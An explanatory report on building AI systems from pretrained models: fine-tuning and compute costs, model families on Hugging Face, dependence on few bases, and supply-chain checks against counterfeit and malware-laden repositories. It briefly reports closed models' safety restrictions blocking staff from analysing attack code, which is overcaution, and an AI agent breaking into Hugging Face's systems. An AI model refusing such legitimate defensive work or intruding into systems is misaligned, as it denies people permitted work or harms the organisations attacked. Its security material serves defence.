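# Building on pretrained models: fine-tuning as standard practice and the security of inherited components

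## Why developers start from a pretrained model

A pretrained model is a neural network that one organisation has trained on a very large, general dataset and that others use as the starting point for their own systems. A developer who needs a model for a particular job, such as sorting support tickets or answering questions about contracts, usually trains a pretrained model a little further. Very few developers train a new model from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model saves an enormous amount of computing, but the finished system then contains parts that its developer did not make and often cannot fully examine.

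### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, performs multiplications and additions through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The weights that result from trillions of these comparisons determine what the model does.

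Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on a widely used family of models, describes next-token prediction over about 15 trillion tokens, much of it text from the web. Nobody has to label that text, because the text itself supplies the next token as the answer. After pretraining, the model has learned a good deal about language and many facts, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

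Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller dataset or task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. SFT updates the same weights by the same method as pretraining, but in smaller steps and on different text. Meta ran several rounds of fine-tuning before releasing the "Instruct" versions of Llama 3, so a developer who adapts one of those is fine-tuning a model Meta had already fine-tuned.

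Pretraining on general text helps with narrow tasks because both draw on much of the same knowledge. Predicting the next word across a large slice of the web takes grammar, facts, tone and some tracking of who did what to whom. A model that sorts support tickets needs most of that too, and if it were trained from scratch, it would have to learn all of it from the tickets. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested the effect by training the same network with and without pretraining. The pretrained version averaged 74.7 across eight language tasks, compared with 59.9 for the other. The gain varied widely by task. Pretraining raised the score from 18.9 to 45.4 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, but only from 53.8 to 56.0 on a small set of about 2,500 inference problems,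 where an older kind of network did better.

The saving in labelled data can be just as large. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 100 labelled film reviews and matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews added, the same 100 labels matched a hundred times as many. (The paper's abstract gives only the second figure and leaves out the unlabelled reviews, which a developer with an unusual task may not have.)

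### Models made from other models

A base model is an existing model that someone uses to make another, called a derived model, by fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Developers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can share as a separate file. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, stays small because it represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually without further training.

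Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct FP8*, for example, is Meta's model reduced from 16 bits per parameter to 8, which roughly halves the disk space and memory it needs. Distillation is a looser form of reuse in which one model trains on another's outputs, so it inherits behaviour but not weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and a model hub is a website where people publish and download models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. In one of its examples, a Granite model from IBM had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the whole family came to 147 models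 over five generations. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model depends on the work of everyone who made the models it descends from.

Developers who train a model from scratch may still use earlier models to do it. In July 2026 the startup Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model it built from scratch. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Meta used Llama 2 to help decide which web pages were good enough for training Llama 3.

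### What starting from a base saves

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual rule of thumb for training compute. To process one token, the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs 2 operations per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how far each weight should move and costs about 4 more. That makes 6 operations per weight per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore

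C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 8 billion parameters:

- Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Pretraining takes 1.5 million times as much compute as fine-tuning. The number of parameters cancels out, so this factor is the ratio of the two token counts and is the same for a model of any size. It grows as pretraining datasets grow. In its compute estimates for a dozen open models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining that model took 3.6 million times as much compute as the same fine-tuning job would.

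The shortcut underestimates the computation because it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which increases with the length of the text. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, counts the major operations individually and gets 6.74 × 10²⁴. For the same model and 15 trillion tokens, the shortcut gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 7% less. Researchers also differ over which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between amounts that differ by a factor of a million.

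Meta reports that training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 1.46 million GPU hours on H100 chips, or about 167 years on a single chip. The fine-tuning job, with 1.5 million times less computation, would take roughly one hour. A real job would take longer, because developers pass over the data several times, use the chip less efficiently and discard trial runs. But even if the estimate were too low by a factor of a hundred, the job would take about 100 GPU hours, which a small company can rent.

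Measured times also show a large gap between pretraining and fine-tuning for an older, much smaller model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained their larger model for four days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPU devices, about 1,500 device-hours. Anyone starting from the pretrained weights could reproduce each of the paper's results in at most one hour on a single device, less than a thousandth of the device time used for pretraining.

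The formula counts only arithmetic. Before pretraining, Meta's team also had to collect the text, remove duplicates and personal information, sort documents into 176 languages and train small models to find the best mixture. A developer who starts from Llama doesn't have to repeat any of this. Most of the remaining work is getting good examples and testing. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. At 500 tokens each, 500 examples are 250,000 tokens, so 10 million is a generous allowance.

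### From ImageNet to open weights

Starting from a pretrained model became common in computer vision first. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) took OverFeat, a network trained to classify objects in photographs from the ImageNet challenge, and fed its internal outputs to simple classifiers for quite different recognition tasks. The reused features competed well with highly tuned specialist methods. Within a few years, fine-tuning an ImageNet model had become the normal way to build an applied vision system.

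Fine-tuning took longer to work well for text. Early attempts to fine-tune language models overfitted small datasets or needed millions of documents from the target domain. Fine-tuning could also erase what a model had learned in pretraining, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. ULMFiT, a method Howard and Ruder published in January 2018, avoided this largely by changing the pretrained model gradually. It took smaller steps in the earlier layers, which hold more general features, and when training the final classifier it began adjusting the layers one at a time, starting from the last. Errors fell by 18 to 24% on most of the six datasets they tested.

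Two more papers that year showed that one pretrained model could be fine-tuned for many language tasks. Radford and colleagues pretrained a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models since, on about 7,000 unpublished books. After fine-tuning, it set records on 9 of 12 tasks. Devlin and colleagues at Google then pretrained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in each passage and training the model to fill them in. Starting from the same pretrained weights and adding a single output layer for each task, they set records on 11 tasks. They put the weights online for anyone to use.

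By 2021 nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation models" for them, which is still in use. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself and other systems are built on it. They also warned that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". The warning was based on the structure of the field, with social bias as the main example, so one still has to measure whether a particular defect survives a particular round of fine-tuning.

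Access to large language models had meanwhile narrowed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It then offered GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that people could steer with written instructions alone, through its own interface. Meta reversed the trend in 2023 by releasing the weights of its large general-purpose models Llama and Llama 2 to developers. In July 2024 it released a 405-billion-parameter version that performed about as well as GPT-4 in Meta's own tests.

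### Three ways to use someone else's model

A developer can prompt a model through its provider's interface, fine-tune it on the provider's servers, or download the weights and change them. These options differ in how much of the model the developer can inspect.

| Way of using the model | What the developer can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting through an interface | Their own prompts and the replies | The weights, the training data, and whatever the provider runs around the model |
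| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | The above, plus their own training examples, a few settings and the training metrics | The weights, both before and after tuning |
| Downloading the weights | The weights, the files that come with them, the licence and the code that loads them | Usually the pretraining data and much of the training history |

Fine-tuning on a provider's servers is the easiest of these to misjudge, because it feels like making a model. On Google's service, the developer picks a Gemini model, uploads a file of examples and may set the number of passes, the adapter size and the learning rate. The service returns a model name and an address for sending requests. The tuned model exists only on Google's servers, for as long as Google runs it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after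 6 January 2027. It shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, so any built on GPT-4.1 are due to stop working on 14 January 2027.

Some services let developers fine-tune open-weight models without running their own hardware. Google tunes these models on its own machines, and Google Cloud's *Tune an open model* explains how to export the result and deploy it elsewhere. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* covers the launch of another such service.

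Downloading the weights gives developers the most control. Companies can train the model on private data and run the result on machines they control, a demand that Thinking Machines hopes to meet with Inkling. The company says Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today" (quoted by the developer and blogger Willison) and recommends it as a base for customisation. However, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model are unlabelled numbers, and no one can tell by reading them what the model will do with an unusual input. Open-weight releases also do not normally include the training text. Meta's paper gives the proportions of its mixture (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, the rest code and other languages) but does not publish the corpus.

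### What comes along with the base

A developer who starts from a pretrained model inherits its abilities along with its biases, its gaps and anything deliberately planted in it. A short fine-tuning run may leave most of these in place. A developer who only sends prompts to a hosted model is exposed to the same behaviour but doesn't take on the model's files.

A developer who downloads a model also depends on its files and on the software that loads and serves it. Besides the weights, the files include settings, the table used to split text into tokens, and often a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Files in some formats can run code on the user's computer as soon as they are opened. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page on Hugging Face provides a few lines of code that download and start the model with Hugging Face's own library, and instructions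 for separate serving programs such as vLLM. The library and the serving programs are other people's code, with their own bugs and updates.

In principle, a derived model also inherits licence terms from its parent model. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tend to move from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's terms. Someone who reads only the newest model's licence can miss a condition set two generations earlier.

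A derived model can also inherit the original's reputation. Derived models often keep the original's name, as NVIDIA's compressed Llama does, and users may trust them because they trust the original maker. But Meta ran its safety tests on the weights it released, and the results do not automatically hold for a version that someone else has fine-tuned, merged or compressed and uploaded with "Llama" in the title.

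## How far building on existing models has spread and what it changed

Fine-tuning is the most common way to make one published model from another. It is harder to establish whether most published models were built from another model. The best evidence on both questions comes from Hugging Face, where developers can name a model's parent in its description and researchers can collect the descriptions in bulk.

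### Counting the models that have a parent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the descriptions of all 1,817,398 public models on the site on 25 June 2025. Of these, 540,838 were derived models whose developers had named at least one parent. Fine-tuning, in which the researchers included adapters, accounted for 79% of the derived models, quantization for 19% and merging for 2%.

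Models with a declared relation drew 88% of all downloads. Chen and colleagues counted a model as related if it had a parent or if someone had made another model from it, so a popular base model counts as soon as anyone publishes a quantized copy. Base models drew 82% of downloads, and derived models, including fine-tuned ones, drew about 15%, with some models in both groups. When the researchers divided each line of descent into three equal parts, models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads and models in the last third averaged 1,029.

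Between March and July 2025, an average week added 7,432 derived models and 192 base models, or about 39 to 1. The base count may be too low, because a new model counted as a base only once someone had declared a descendant of it. A model trained from scratch that nobody had built on yet fell among the 19,687 new models a week with no declared relation, which made up 72% of all uploads.

Across the whole hub, 69% of models have no declared relation. Some of these are original, and others are derived models whose developers left the field blank. To find out how often that happens, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 378 popular text-generation models by hand. They found that 172 of the 177 declared parents were correct, and that 79 of the 201 models with no declared parent had one, including a Gemma model that Google had fine-tuned from its own base. By these counts, about 251 of the 378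 models, or 66%, were derived.

That percentage can't represent the whole hub, because the sample came from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Text models make up over 90% of the merged and quantized models whose task is known. Most models on the hub are also far less popular than those in the sample. According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report, cited by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

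Two simple extrapolations from the audit show how uncertain the total is:

- In the sample, 31% of derived models had no correctly declared parent. If that held everywhere, about 42% of all models on the hub would be derived.
- In the sample, 39% of the models that named no parent had one anyway. If that held everywhere, the figure would be about 57%.

Both assumptions fit the sample equally well, but one puts the share of derived models on the hub above half and the other puts it below. Fine-tuning dominates among models declared as derived, but these data do not show whether most models on the hub are derived.

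Even the first of those conclusions depends on what one counts. Chen and colleagues also classified lines of descent by their most frequent operation, which was merging in 48.5% of them and fine-tuning in 45.4%. A merged model has two or more parents, and each parent adds its own lines of descent, so a few merges can create many lines.

Quantization may also have become more common since 2025. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually in quantized form. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, the number of repositories declaring GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, while the number declaring Hugging Face's main software library grew by 16%.

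### Fine-tuning and prompting inside companies

These counts don't show whether companies mostly fine-tune models or prompt them. A company that prompts a hosted model publishes nothing on the hub, and neither does one that fine-tunes a model and keeps it private. The August report includes this caveat, as The AI Wire notes. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to "discover, evaluate, customize and deploy AI", but that description fits a firm that downloads one model unchanged as well as one that fine-tunes dozens.

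Records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, give a partial view of which models people prompt. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compared these records with counts of new derived models. Meta's share of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but its Llama models were still the base for about 10% of new derived models. DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025, but people did not build a comparable number of derivatives from them.

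People evidently choose different models for prompting and for adapting. But the OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means only that Meta had dropped out of the top ten. OpenRouter's customers are also not a representative sample of companies. Only a survey of companies could show how many prompt models and how many adapt them.

It is also unclear whether hosted fine-tuning is growing or shrinking. Models tuned on a provider's servers appear in no public catalogue, so researchers can't count them as Chen and colleagues counted the models on the hub. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which is a reason not to assume growth.

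### Families and lines of descent

Chen and colleagues grouped the related models into 25,184 families, each starting from a base model with no declared parent. About 80% of the families had five members or fewer, and 117 had more than a thousand. The ten largest contained 173,593 models, or 31% of all related models.

Size is a poor guide to how active a family is. The researchers also measured the largest families at the start and end of a 17-week period in 2025:

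| Base model | Maker | Family size on 12 March | Family size on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | Black Forest Labs | 22,725 | 32,796 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 32,535 | 32,560 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Alibaba | 30,653 | 30,621 |
| Gemma 2B | Google | 23,896 | 23,885 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 10,919 | 13,875 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 10,288 | 11,221 |

The two Qwen1.5 families and the Gemma 2B family had practically stopped growing. Together they had about 87,000 members, roughly half the total for the ten largest families. Some of these models may never have been used much. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in their June 2024 counts mostly to spam, which got through even though they excluded models with five downloads or fewer.

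A chain of descent runs from a base model through each model built on the previous one, ending at a model that nobody has built on. Chen and colleagues counted 1,008,871 chains, with an average length of 6 steps. About 60% had five steps or fewer, and 6% had more than fifteen. A typical model is probably closer to its original base than the average suggests, because each merge multiplies the number of chains and long chains are concentrated in a few heavily merged families.

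The longest chain had 40 steps, all labelled as fine-tuning. It started from Command R, a language model by the company Cohere, and ended with "command-r-1-layer". Judging by its name, the chain seems to be a series of copies with fewer and fewer layers. If so, it is a poor example of many developers successively improving a model.

Laufer and colleagues studied what changes from one generation of models to the next. They treated each model's metadata (such as its listed task, language and licence) like DNA and measured how much of it two models shared, giving more weight to rarer terms. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were more alike than distant ones. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child.

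If the changes were purely random, the parent and child would probably be closer, since only one set of changes separates them. The result therefore suggests that developers tend to make the same changes. For example, descendants of multilingual models tended to list only English. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions and did not test the weights, so a model listed as English-only may still handle the other languages its base learned.

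### Which bases developers choose

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and the new models that developers made from them each month. The leading source of base models changed twice in just over two years. Models from the French company Mistral AI were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen reached 69% in February 2026. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the share built on European models fell to 4%.

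The 69% may partly reflect Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that same month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. They left out copies converted to GGUF and similar formats, and anything built on a model outside their list.

The August report gives a running total instead of a monthly share. In the passage Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. The Qwen total was 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories and was growing by about 180 to 210 a day, but Qwen derivatives made up only about 5% of the 2.96 million models on the hub. That percentage is much lower than Lambert and Brand's because the hub also contains older models, image and audio models, and models with no declared parent.

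Hugging Face (2026) published its next survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Fall 2026*, on 30 November. It put the Qwen total above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's own figure was already more than 300,000 in August. Alibaba does not explain how it counted in the statement as Rai relays it, so Hugging Face's lower number is safer to use.

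Raw totals also favour small models, which are cheap to run and which automated software tests download over and over. To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in that size class after t days

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B still scored about 20 on this measure six months after release. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1, meaning it had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model at the same age. American open models can therefore still attract heavy use, even though developers now base most new derivatives on Chinese ones.

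Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantizations, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to the August report, as cited by 华尔街见闻. The exceptions included Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Trinity-Large from the startup Arcee AI.

This finding combines two different kinds of reliance. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories in that period, many of them versions of models optimised for their own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original base model of that size. A chipmaker that converts a Chinese model so that customers can run it relies on that model less than a company that builds its main product on one.

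Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, is an example of the second kind. It built its coding model Composer 2 on the weights of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Lambert and Brand list Kimi K2.5 as the fifth most downloaded model above 250 billion parameters, with 11.7 million downloads by May 2026. But Cursor sells access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so the model appears in none of the public family trees. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people depend on a base, because a company can download it once and serve it to any number of customers.

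### Who can build models, and what researchers study

Developers outside the large companies have benefited most obviously. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI became much less dominant, while unaffiliated developers and community organisations gained ground, as did Chinese companies in 2025. Much of the community's work is making other people's models easier to use. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models counted in an August report.

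Holding the weights also lets people use a model where a hosted service would be unavailable or unsuitable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work. The AI Wire reports that the staff finished the analysis with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

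Developers give up less capability by choosing an open model than they once did. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. Hugging Face's autumn survey puts the gap at two to five months, according to 凤凰网. 凤凰网 also gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 scored higher in one web-design test. That test doesn't establish that the two models are equal, but a developer building a narrow product may only need the open one to be good enough.

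Building on existing models has also given researchers new things to study. When each team trained its own network for each task, there was little reason to ask what a model had inherited. Now Laufer and colleagues can trace how licences and languages change down a family of models, and Chen and colleagues can test a parent model and its child to see whether a weakness has passed between them. This work depends on public weights and on developers recording which models they built on, which many don't do.

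Researchers can learn only a limited amount from downloaded weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can adapt these models and measure how they behave, but they can't repeat the pretraining to find out why.

### Dependence on a few bases and one hub

The August report found that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Developers do switch suppliers when they start new projects, as the successive leads of Mistral, Meta and Alibaba show, but finished systems change more slowly. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough.

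The most-downloaded models are also old. According to The AI Wire, none of the top 25 in the August report came out in 2026, and thirteen were dated 2022. Laufer and colleagues point out that Hugging Face gives every model created before March 2022 the same date in that month, so some of the thirteen may be older. A fault in a popular base could therefore matter for years after developers stop using that base for new projects. The family trees show how many models such a fault might reach, but they don't show how many it would affect.

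When a foreign model's weights are public, its developer can't take back copies that companies have already downloaded. But it can stop publishing new versions or attach stricter terms to them. If Alibaba did this with Qwen, a company in Ohio that had built on it would have to keep an ageing model or switch to another supplier. Users of hosted models can lose access much faster. Rai mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Foreign businesses that had built on the model through its interface had no copy to fall back on.

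A country can avoid both kinds of reliance by training its own base. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A country that does this has to pay for pretraining, and its base still has to be good enough for people to choose it over Qwen.

Most public models, whatever their country of origin, also pass through one website, Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand caution that developers also use the Chinese hub ModelScope and that cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models. But Hugging Face is the main place where developers find models and the source of the records behind nearly all the figures above.

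On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, continue to support competing chips and cloud services, and not require Nvidia hardware. He also argued that Nvidia's engineers could make the platform safer and more reliable. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and is, by Huang's account, the largest contributor of open models and data to the site. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own the site where its competitors publish their models and where developers get the software to run them on rival chips.

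The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 28 October 2026). Such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*).

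## Checking what a downloaded model is and where it came from

A model page on Hugging Face consists mostly of what the uploader typed into it. The uploader chooses the title, writes the description, and fills in the licence and the parent model or leaves them blank. Someone who wants to use the model can check much of this, and it makes sense to do so in this order:

1. Confirm that the account belongs to the organisation that made the model.
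2. Fix the exact version, so that every later download fetches the same files.
3. Compare the hashes of the files with hashes from an independent source.
4. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
5. Read the licence, along with the licences of the models it descends from.
6. Trace the parents, and test the claimed parentage if something important depends on it.

### The publisher

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. Its page copied the original description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

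The page logged about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. Checking the account name would have stopped this attack, because the page belonged to "Open-OSS" and OpenAI publishes as "openai". Following a link from the maker's website, rather than searching the hub, is safer still.

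The account name was less useful for spotting the counterfeit Qwen2 models that the company Pluto Security reported in October 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories under seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no real model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the user's server. Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it. After the site removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

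None of the accounts was Alibaba's, but that alone proves little because outsiders legitimately publish test versions and conversions of other people's models. A user who checked the most popular repository would have found no genuine Qwen2 weights. The attack also depended on users allowing the model's own Python code to run, so refusing to run code from an unknown account would have stopped all 31.

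### The exact version

A model downloaded under the right account name can still come from the wrong party. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by account name followed by model name. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the old account name.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what an attacker could do with an abandoned account name. The researchers searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They then registered abandoned account names on Hugging Face and uploaded their own models under the old model names. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, both cloud services fetched the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the environment running them. After the team reported the problem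 in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models without an owner.

Users are least likely to notice the switch after a company has moved its models to a new account. If the owner deletes an account without moving its models, downloads fail until someone else takes the name. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. But if the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that fetch models by names an attacker could claim.

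The defence is to request a particular commit as well as a name. A commit is one saved state of the repository and has its own long identifier. A newly registered account does not contain the old commit unless someone uploads the original files and history again, so the download either fails or returns the original files.

Fixing the version also helps when the publisher later makes a model malicious. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker first hid a Windows trojan in the model files, then updated the chat template to make the model print the command for unpacking it. A user who had stayed on the earlier version would not have received the new template, though the dormant trojan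 would still have been on their disk.

Ordinary changes are much more common. Chen and colleagues found that about one model in ten changed over 17 weekly snapshots, while the metadata reflected only 0.1% of the update information. An average of 6,190 models a week disappeared. A fixed version doesn't help once the publisher has deleted the repository, so Unit 42 recommends that production systems load models from the company's own storage, after scanning and verifying the copy.

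### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of a 15 GB file changes about half the bits of the hash. Finding another file with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. It is therefore safe to treat two files with the same SHA-256 hash as identical.

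A commit identifier is also a hash. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, computes it from the repository's contents and the previous commit's identifier. In place of a large weight file, the repository stores a small text file containing the weight file's SHA-256 hash, so specifying a commit also specifies the exact weights. But Git normally uses an older function, SHA-1, for its own identifiers, and researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. For an important model, it is worth recording the SHA-256 hashes separately, for example in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's parts.

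A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the one somebody hashed. A counterfeit page can list matching hashes for its own files, so the reference hash has to come from somewhere else, such as the maker's own website or a copy that the company has already tested.

Hashes also don't cover anything a program downloads while it runs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter downloaded its harmful part from another website, so the attacker could replace that part without changing any file in the repository.

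### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects the hashes to a publisher. The publisher creates a linked pair of keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. To sign a model, the publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key. An altered file will not match its hash in the manifest, and nobody can sign a new manifest without the private key. The Open Source Security Foundation offers a free tool that signs models this way.

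The user still has to know whose key made a signature. A publisher can post its public key on its own website, or a certificate authority can certify that the key belongs to the publisher. Sigstore, a free signing service, has signers log in with an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. The user must then check that the certificate names the expected account, because a stranger's signature can also be valid.

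A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe. A company can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data, and an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key.

If the original makers had signed their models and users had required those signatures, the attacks using the false Privacy Filter and the re-registered names would have failed. Signing would not have stopped the campaign Düzgün found, because the attacker published both the first version and the update and could have signed both.

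### Licences and missing records

Users mostly depend on what the uploader wrote to learn a model's licence and parent models. Chen and colleagues audited 378 popular models and found that 28% had no licence and 83% had no performance figures. Of the models that needed a reference to a training dataset, 77% had none. A company that uses a model without a licence has no clear permission to put it in a product.

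The records for less popular models are probably worse. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models on the hub had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limitations. Half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words. Cards also tend to get shorter with each generation of derived models, and more of their text comes from templates and automatic tools.

A model's listed licence can also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that, as models are derived from one another, Meta's Llama 3 licence tends to appear earlier than the permissive Apache 2.0. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name. It also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out to ask Meta for permission. Apache 2.0 has neither condition, but the maker of a fine-tune can't cancel Meta's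 terms by choosing a different licence on the upload form. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open licences outweighs the pressure to comply, but this is a hypothesis based on metadata, and they didn't hear it from developers.

A model's record may also omit ancestors whose terms apply. In the audit, declared parents were 97% correct but only 69% complete, so an empty parent field is not evidence that a model was trained from scratch.

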